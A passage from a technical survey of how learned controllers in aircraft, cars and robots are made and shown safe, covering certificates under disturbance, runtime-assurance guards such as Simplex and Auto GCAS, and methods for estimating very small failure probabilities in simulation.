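A certificate can remain valid even if the assumed slip rate is somewhat wrong. In the staircase example, the assumed rate is 10%, but $V$ still decreases on average at any rate below 25%, so the certificate still holds. At 35% it no longer holds, and the robot falls in 2.1% of runs, more than twice the 1% allowed. Developers could use the verifier to prove the conditions for a range of slip rates instead of one.

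If engineers know only the largest possible disturbance, they can use a theorem given by Li and colleagues. Suppose that without disturbances $V$ falls by at least a fraction $\kappa$ at each step, and that a disturbance adds at most $\nu$. Starting from $V \le \rho$, the next value is at most

$$(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu \;\le\; \rho \qquad \text{if } \nu \le \kappa\rho,$$

so the system never leaves the region. For the cart, let $V = |x|$, which halves at each step. If the network's output can be off by 0.1 m, the cart can never leave a region that extends 0.2 m or more from the centre. An error of up to 0.5 m would still keep it within 1 m. The same argument covers errors in the plant's equations if engineers can put a limit on them. Contraction metrics have a similar property: Dawson and colleagues note that bounded disturbances cause a bounded tracking error, proportional to their size.

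Abate describes an alternative that needs no equations and uses the sample runs from training to give a statistical guarantee for the certificate as well. But like testing, it needs a huge number of samples when failures are rare.

### Hidden states and more variables

Most certificates hold only if the controller receives the full state. A drone with a camera and a few sensors has to estimate the state, and an action that is safe for the estimated state may be dangerous in the true one. Control engineers call this case output feedback. One solution is to treat the estimation error as part of the state, and to require $V$ to fall as the true state and the error change together. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yang and others for training Lyapunov controllers with output feedback. Including the error doubles the number of variables in the proof if the estimate covers every state variable,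 which makes the proof even harder to scale. For a camera, the proof also needs a model of the images.

Dividing a task into parts can keep each proof small. Žikelić (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot that must cross a nine-room building without hitting a wall. A single controller for the whole route is hard to verify. The method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a controller and a certificate for each part of the route, but the failure probabilities add up. If the robot passes through five rooms and each certificate guarantees a 99% chance of success, the guarantee for the whole route is only about 95%. The method works only for tasks that divide into stages, and it does not reduce the number of state variables within a stage.

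Žikelić still lists scalability as work in progress. For one larger problem, a simulated drone flying among 1,024 others, the method uses no verifier. Instead, a monitor records each time the drone breaks one of the certificate's conditions in flight, and developers use these cases to retrain the controller and the certificate. A broken condition can give warning before a collision, but the monitor checks only the states the drone visits, so the result is no longer a proof.

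## Can a simpler system guard a controller that cannot be proved safe?

A simple, verified system can guard an unproved controller as long as it detects danger while a safe action is still available. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The safety proof covers the guard and the plant, and it holds for any action the learned controller might request. Some fighter jets have carried such a guard since 2014, though it monitors a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

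### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace to papers from 1998 and 2001. It adds four parts to the plant:

- a primary controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify and may only be able to brake
- a monitor, which predicts whether the plant is about to become unsafe
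- a switch, which sends either the primary or the backup controller's action to the plant

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a backup controller to the second steering wheel and brakes in a driving instructor's car. The backup only has to keep the plant safe, not do the primary controller's job.

The monitor can't wait until a safety rule is about to be broken, because by then a crash may be unavoidable. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain, it needs a safe set, which contains only states from which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. At each step, the guard does the following:

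1. Calculate the next state if the plant carries out the primary controller's action.
2. If that state is in the safe set, let the action through.
3. Otherwise, use the backup's action.

If the plant starts in the safe set, it never leaves. At each step, either the guard has checked that the next state is in the set, or the backup has chosen the action, and the backup's actions keep the plant in the set by definition. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so it still holds after retraining.

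For a simple plant, engineers can work out the safe set in advance. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) uses a barrier certificate to derive the rule for switching from a neural controller to a backup on a small electricity network. For a complex plant, the guard can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill or a holding circle. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

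The backup controller doesn't always need its own safety proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a guard that checks the backup's plans during operation instead. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the guard can follow the last plan that passed the check. One case study used neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

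### How early the guard must act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The guard and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 \text{ m}.$$

The guard must act before the gap falls below 43.3 m. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 2 m in either direction, the guard must act at a reading of 45.3 m, because the true gap could already be 43.3 m. The true gap could also be 47.3 m, in which case the car brakes 4 m too early.

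Other uncertainties add more. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Reading at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, dry road | 43.3 m |
| Distance wrong by up to 2 m | 45.3 m |
| Guard checks only every 0.1 s | 47.3 m |
| Speed wrong by up to 1 m/s | 51.4 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond | 58.5 m |
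| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 80.1 m |

A guard set for the last row would brake at almost twice the necessary distance on a dry road with good sensors. A guard set for a dry road would brake too late in rain, unless it could measure the road's grip.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Sudden switches to full braking are unpleasant for passengers and wear out the brakes. A safety filter avoids them by making the smallest change to the requested action that keeps the plant safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard optimisation problem:

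$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(x)\,u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action the learned controller requests, $U$ is the set of actions the machine can perform, and each inequality is a barrier condition written in terms of the action. Computers can solve problems of this form at every control step.

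For the car, we ignore the response delay and let $h = v^2/12 - d$, where $d$ is the gap. This is the braking distance minus the gap, so a positive $h$ means that the car can no longer stop in time. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, $h$ changes at the rate $v + vu/6$. The barrier condition with $\gamma = 1$ per second becomes

$$u \le 6\left(\frac{d - v^2/12}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It must brake at at least 1 m/s² when the gap is 50 m, 4 m/s² at 40 m, and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m. If the learned controller is already braking harder than required, the filter changes nothing. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter's problem always has a solution. Without that property, the filter could reach a state where no possible action meets the conditions, and safety would not be guaranteed.

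### Safe sets from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The car's safe set follows from one line of algebra. For less simple plants, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can calculate the largest possible safe set numerically. Let $\ell(x)$ be the margin from danger in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The computer starts with $V = \ell$ at every point of a grid and repeatedly applies

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\},$$

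where $f$ gives the next state, $u$ is the guard's action and $w$ is a disturbance such as wind. This resembles the Bellman equation behind VerticalCAS, but it uses the worst disturbance instead of an average over all of them. Once the values settle, $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the guard acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible.

The safe set contains every state with $V(x) \ge 0$. The guard lets the learned controller act until $V$ is close to zero, then overrides it with the action that maximises the worst-case $V$. No other guard could intervene later and still guarantee safety under the same assumptions. But computing $V$ requires a grid that becomes far too large for plants with many state variables. The guard in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre,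 which needs no grid but gives a smaller safe set.

### Shields for decision problems

In a Markov decision process, a shield is a list of allowed actions for each state. To compute one, software marks the unsafe states and removes every action that could lead to a marked state. It then marks any state with no actions left, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The actions that remain can never lead to an unsafe state.

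This method fails when every action carries some risk. In the earlier staircase example, each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot the wrong way. The software would mark cell 5, which is next to the stairs in cell 6, then cell 4, and so on until it had marked every cell except the goal.

A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action if the chance of a fall exceeds a limit, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the limit is 1% and the learned policy selects a move towards the stairs. The chance of a fall is about 0.12% from cell 2, so the shield allows the move, but 1.1% from cell 3, so the shield blocks it. In cell 4 even retreating carries a risk of 1.2%, so the shield can only choose the least dangerous action. The limit applies to each decision separately, so a robot that keeps returning to cell 3 takes a new risk on each visit, and its total risk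 can far exceed 1%.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) applies a shield to an aircraft's up-and-down motion at hypersonic speed. The learner chooses only from allowed actions, during and after training. The method relies on dividing the aircraft's states into a finite number of cells, and the paper leaves uncertainty and larger vehicle models for future work.

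### Guards that act on a belief

All these guards require the current state as input. If only a belief over states is available, a guard can require an action to be safe in every state with nonzero probability, or limit the total probability of the states in which the action is unsafe.

The car example assumed that the sensor error was never more than 2 m. Suppose instead that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, and that the reading is the guard's only information. At a reading of 45.3 m, there is a 16% chance that the car is too close. To reduce this to one in a thousand, the guard must act at 49.5 m, and for one in a million it must act at 52.8 m. The last figure depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where engineers have the fewest measurements.

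Hidden objects are harder to handle because a guard that allows for every possibility must always be able to stop if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If a pedestrian could appear 10 m ahead, the car in the example would have to slow to about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h, at each van. A guard that accepts some risk could allow a higher speed, but it would need a reliable estimate of how often pedestrians step out.

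A shield can also work with the set of states that have a probability above zero. It allows an action only if the action is safe in every state in the set and leads only to sets from which a safe action will still be available. This avoids relying on exact probabilities, but a system with just 20 states has about a million possible sets. For continuous plants, Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that predict a tube of possible future states and switch to the backup when the tube includes an unsafe state.

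### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known guard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 incident in which a student F-16 pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

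Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of that recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. It acts when the path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground. Its designers ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". For example, it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off.

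In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide how late an automatic recovery system should act. Based on the results, the developers counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance if the aircraft could have waited at least 1.5 seconds longer and still missed the ground.

According to the U.S. Air Force, tests of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries, if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a working aircraft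 flies into the ground. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not show how often it acts needlessly or fails to act.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for testing flight software. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 ft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, the rule of three would show only that pilots need to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven.

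The guard in those tests was a person. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested an automatic one on the same aircraft, with a human pilot as the primary controller. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre and finds $m$, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,m\}}.$$

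With a large margin, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies as usual. At zero margin, the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly control passes between them.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits. G-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The guard also acted earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup countered each other. The model left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point.

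*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already put a related guard over a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft 27 times over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that a parallel programme put another company's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested improved rules for keeping such agents within set limits. This programme comes closest to testing the full design, an automatic guard over an AI pilot in flight, but Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened or whether any limit was exceeded.

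There seems to be no comparable public record for a guard over a learned driving policy on the road.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM, a standards organisation, published its first standard for runtime assurance on drones in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design, for functions that developers cannot certify by traditional methods. It is also meant to let developers update such a function after certification with few changes to the approval. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

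The strict requirements fall on the guard. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the draft of this edition, explain that if a function needs the highest assurance level, every part of its guard does too. An input manager must check data before the guard uses them. At every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour, and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, developers must add it or forbid operation.

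### Does the learned part still need evidence?

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, claimed in a 2020 presentation that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture stops them from affecting safety. This is true in the mathematical model for the hazards the guard covers. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a guard should add to confidence in the primary controller, not substitute for that confidence.

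The guard and the controller often share sensors, so one fault can disable both. In the earlier example, the two failed together once in a billion hours. If a sensor fault blinds both once in 10 million hours, the combined failure rate is about 100 times higher, however good the guard's logic is. In December 2023, an F-16 crashed in bad weather after the failure of a single navigation unit disabled its main flight and navigation instruments, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS has to stay inactive if a system it depends on fails, because with wrong attitude data it could pull an aircraft into the ground. The pilot is then left without its protection.

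Needless interventions can be dangerous, for example when a car brakes hard in front of a lorry, and they can lead people to disable the guard. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause a needless intervention about every 28 hours.

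The guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is unsafe. If another car cuts in 20 m ahead and brakes, the gap may already be too short for any guard to prevent a crash. Two guards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might steer an aircraft away from the ground and into forbidden airspace.

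Finally, when the guard overrides a policy that was trained without it, the policy may end up in a state it never encountered in training. If the guard works perfectly, this only makes the policy perform worse. But if the guard misses one dangerous case in 10,000, and unfamiliar states make the policy cause ten times as many such cases, there will also be ten times as many accidents.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe action and later return control to it. They tested this on a rover and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Developers can also train the network with the guard on from the start, but the network may come to rely on the guard because the guard prevents the results of its mistakes. In either case, developers have to measure how often the network needs the guard while the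 two run together, and again after each retraining.

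## How can a very small failure probability be estimated?

Engineers can estimate a very small failure probability in simulation by running mostly dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare those situations are. With a good choice of situations, tens of thousands of runs can replace a billion. But the estimated error can be small even when these methods miss a whole class of failures. Every estimate also depends on the simulator giving each dangerous situation the right probability.

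### Plain Monte Carlo

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations at random with their natural frequencies, runs the controller in each one and counts the failures. If a run fails with probability $p$, the estimate from $n$ runs has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

If each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$. The relative standard error of the estimated probability is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For a probability of 10⁻⁷, that means about a billion runs. By the rule of three, about 30 million runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁷, but this gives only an upper limit, not an estimate.

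Monte Carlo simulation is slow but reliable. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) notes that its accuracy does not depend on how many random inputs a run has or which combinations of them cause a failure. It works well when failures are not too rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, on 75 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter with ACAS X and 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS. At those rates the simulation contains tens of thousands of near collisions, so the sampling error is below 1%.

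### Importance sampling

Suppose a car's distance sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the car hits an obstacle if the sensor reads more than 10.4 m too far. The probability of that is 10⁻⁷. Importance sampling draws the errors from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which crashes are common. If the proposal is centred on 10.4 m, half the runs crash. To correct for this, each crash counts only by its weight:

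$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{crashes}} w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $f$ is the natural probability density of the error $x$ and $q$ is its density under the proposal. An error of exactly 10.4 m is about 744,000 times as likely under the proposal as in nature, so a crash at that error counts as 1/744,000 of a crash. Larger errors count for even less. By our calculation, about 600 runs now give an error of 10%.

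The ideal proposal distribution would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. A single run would then give the exact failure probability, but as Beck and Zuev note, building this distribution requires already knowing that probability.

A bad proposal can be worse than none. Suppose the car also crashes if the sensor reads more than 9.8 m too short, because the car brakes hard for no reason and the lorry behind runs into it. This adds 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, making the true total 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. But the proposal centred on 10.4 m produces such a reading only about three times in 10²⁴ runs. The engineers would still get an estimate of 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 10%, when the true probability is almost six times as high. More runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

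This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct. One of those missing crashes would carry a weight of nearly 10¹⁷ and make up for all the repetitions without one, but nobody will ever see such a crash. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual check, the spread of the weighted results, can look good while the estimate is far too low.

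Beck and Zuev show the same effect in a simulated system with two separate sets of failures. They repeated each method 100 times:

| Where the proposal is centred | Average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.0034 | 17% |
| The likeliest known failure in each set | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| A random failure in each set | 0.0032 | 132% |
| The likeliest known failure in one set | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

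In these tests, which had ten random inputs, the most consistent results were wrong by almost half. When Beck and Zuev raised the number of inputs to 100, even the good proposal gave estimates far below the true value. Even one minute of driving, at ten sensor readings a second, has 600 random inputs.

Arief and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They train a network to draw a boundary around all the failures and some safe situations, then estimate the probability that a situation falls inside it, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee requires that making a failing situation more extreme never makes it safe, which is not true of every controller. For example, a car that cuts in very close may trigger emergency braking when one slightly further away would not. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator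 whose error guarantee holds for a finite number of samples.

### The cross-entropy method

Engineers seldom know in advance where the failures are. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal in rounds, choosing from a family such as the normal distributions:

1. Run the simulation with the current proposal, starting from the natural distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous 10% of runs, or all the crashes if more than 10% crash.
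3. Weight these runs as in importance sampling, and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the proposal produces plenty of crashes, then use it for the final estimate.

The fit makes the proposal as close as possible to the ideal one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the sensor that reads too far, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 3.5 m, 6.6 m, 9.6 m and finally 10.8 m when each round has enough runs.

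The method can only find a proposal distribution within the family it searches. A normal distribution has one peak, so if crashes occur on both sides, it may cover one side and miss the other. Arief and colleagues warn that the method can then underestimate the failure probability without anyone noticing.

In a long simulation, importance sampling needs a proposal distribution for every time step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the proposal depend on the simulation's current state, so it can sample different disturbances when a vehicle is already close to failure. On four test systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from plain Monte Carlo and other importance sampling methods.

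### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of near-failures, each only somewhat rarer than the last. In a driving simulation, the levels could be smaller and smaller gaps between two cars:

1. Run 10,000 drives, and find the gap that only the closest 10% get below.
2. Copy each of those 1,000 drives at the moment it passes that gap, and continue the copies with new random disturbances until there are 10,000 drives again.
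3. Find the gap that 10% of the new drives get below, and repeat until enough of them crash.

If a crash lies seven levels down, its probability is $0.1^7 = 10^{-7}$. At each level, 1,000 of the 10,000 drives pass, which gives a squared relative error of $0.9/1000 = 0.0009$. If the levels are independent, the squared errors add up:

$$\sqrt{7 \times 0.0009} \approx 8\%.$$

That takes 70,000 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.6 billion for the same accuracy. In 70,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, the chance of seeing even one crash is below 1%.

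In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same drive have the same beginning and tend to end in similar ways. Subset simulation, a method closely related to splitting, makes new runs by slightly changing the disturbances throughout an old run, and keeps a change only if the run still passes the level. With the correlation Beck and Zuev describe as typical for this method, the error from 70,000 runs doubles to about 16%.

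Splitting also depends on signs of a failure appearing before it happens. If a camera suddenly loses sight of a pedestrian, the drive may look ordinary until a second before the crash, and the algorithm may have discarded it by then. In one test, Beck and Zuev progressively shortened the time in which the system could fail. Splitting estimated the failure probability as zero when that time was below 12 seconds, but subset simulation, which can change a run from its beginning, still worked at 5 seconds.

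*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use techniques like subset simulation but named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation. Beck and Zuev, however, consider subset simulation insensitive to the number of random inputs, so the theory may leave out some of what makes real scenarios difficult.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

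A developer who wants to fix a controller needs examples of its failures. Adaptive stress testing finds them by training an opponent through reinforcement learning. At each step the opponent chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. When the run ends, it receives a bonus if the controller failed, or a penalty based on how far the run was from a failure. The logarithms sum to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest.

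Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X while the Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. The opponent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The method found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other when it began climbing. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and none climbed or descended. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

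A second version of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches in each direction and found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 that occurred with TCAS but not ACAS X.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the opponent chose how the pilots flew. Dropping the opponent's choices and reporting how likely each failure is would not give a rate either, because a rate has to add up all the failures. In the sensor example, the search would return the most likely crash, at a reading 9.8 m too short, and leave out the readings that are too long, which cause a sixth of the crashes. A search that finds no failure, as in the other 82 encounters, does not prove that none exists. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that estimates of failure probability give no guarantee either.

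### Faster tests of automated vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a trained opponent with importance weights to estimate a crash rate. The opponent is a network that decides when a nearby simulated car should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes, so dense reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data. In one comparison, it removed 99.3% of all time steps.

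On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 m in ordinary traffic. With the trained traffic it crashed about once in 300 drives, and the weights brought the estimate back to the ordinary rate. Estimating that rate with a 30% margin of error took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. The same traffic, without retraining, still made tests of a second driving program about 1,000 times faster, which matters for developers who retrain their controllers often. Feng and colleagues also ran a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

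When Feng and colleagues trained the network only on traffic that the network itself controlled, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

Commercial planners are harder to make fail than the simple driving programs in most of this research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where a car cuts in ahead and random errors disturb the truck's estimate of the car's position. A standard simple driving model crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts its crash rate below about 0.15% under these errors.

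Adaptive stress testing made the truck crash in almost 95% of 300 runs, but the crashes tended to follow a single pattern. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs, draws new runs from it, and repeats. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, at about 52 cents of computing each, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. However, its crashes were more varied and much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid crashing. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

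Counting failures can also mislead when a search finds the same failure many times. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore removes duplicates and groups the remaining failures by the sequence of events that led to them.

### Conformal prediction

A planner can also use statistics while it drives. To avoid a pedestrian, it needs to know how far its prediction of the pedestrian's path might be wrong. Conformal prediction works this out from a set of recorded cases called calibration data:

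1. Predict the path in each of $n$ recorded cases, and measure the largest error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and take the error at position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the radius $C$.

With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, $C$ is the 95th smallest error. If $C$ is 1.2 m, the planner keeps the car at least 1.2 m from every predicted position. When a new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is at least 95%. The argument works for any prediction method, though a poor one produces a larger $C$.

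*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds conformal prediction regions into a planner that repeatedly optimises its next few moves, and demonstrates the planner at a simulated junction full of pedestrians. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners that use conformal prediction.

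For very small miss rates, the calculation breaks down. The position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$ must not be greater than $n$, or there is no recorded error to use and the region has to be infinite. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1,$$

so a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ takes about ten million recorded cases. Even then, $C$ is the largest error ever recorded. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. To be 95% confident in the particular set they have, they need 30 million cases, which is the rule of three again. A miss does not always cause a crash, since the car may be nowhere near the pedestrian, so the crash rate can be much lower than $\delta$. But the method does not show how much lower.

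The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. Suppose engineers achieve a miss rate of 10⁻⁷, but one in a million cases on the road is of a kind the recordings don't include, such as a person falling off an electric scooter, and the prediction misses in half of these. That adds 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the true miss rate is six times the guaranteed rate. The same increase would be negligible if the miss rate were 5%.

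Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the prediction region after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success. The long-run share of misses then approaches the target even if conditions change. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this method to planning. But the region grows only after a prediction has failed, and misses can cluster in the most dangerous moments. With a target of 10⁻⁷, a car would hardly ever record a miss that could be used to adjust the region.

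### When the simulator is wrong

Every simulated estimate relies on assumed probabilities for sensor errors and for what other people do. Small mistakes in these assumptions can matter far more than the sampling error. If the standard deviation of a distance sensor's error is 2.2 m instead of the assumed 2 m, readings more than 10.4 m too long are 11 times as common as the simulation assumes. An engineer could run the simulation until the sampling error was 1% and still get an estimate that is too low by a factor of 11.

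Treating errors as independent can distort the estimate even more. Suppose a crash requires five bad readings in a row, and 1% of readings are bad. The probability that five consecutive readings are all bad is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent, but about 0.7% if a bad reading is followed by another 90% of the time, as might happen in fog.

A simulator's errors can raise or lower the estimated failure probability. The simulator that Lee and colleagues used leaves out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first advisory, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are rarer in reality than in the model. But its sensors have no noise and its pilots always obey after a fixed delay, which probably makes some real failures too rare or impossible in the simulation. Warner and colleagues avoid measuring the truck's sensors by assuming the largest errors a specification would allow. This is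 a reasonable way to search for failures, but a crash rate under those errors would not be the rate on the road.

Feng and colleagues' claim that their estimate is unbiased has the same limit. Their weighted crash rate has the same expected value as the crash rate in their simulated ordinary traffic, which they modelled on recordings of real driving. If the simulated drivers brake more cautiously than real drivers do, both rates will be too low.

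Researchers can check simulated traffic against crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes NeuralNDE, a simulator that learned from data how people drive. At one roundabout, it produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality, and its mix of crash types and severities resembled five years of police reports. This is unusually good evidence for a simulator, but it comes from a place with only human drivers and a crash about every 8,000 km driven. It doesn't show how people would react to an automated car that stops unexpectedly.

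Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that simulated results have value in a safety case only if developers also validate their tools, including the models of sensors, vehicles and people. They describe the total risk as a sum over scenarios:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{s} \text{exposure}(s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s) \times \text{severity}(s).$$

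Simulation can estimate how likely the car is to crash in a given scenario, but how often the scenario occurs has to be estimated from recorded driving. If a scenario never appears in a million kilometres of recordings, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about three occurrences per million kilometres. If the car crashes in a tenth of such cases, the scenario could still cause up to 3 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per kilometre, however precise the simulation is.

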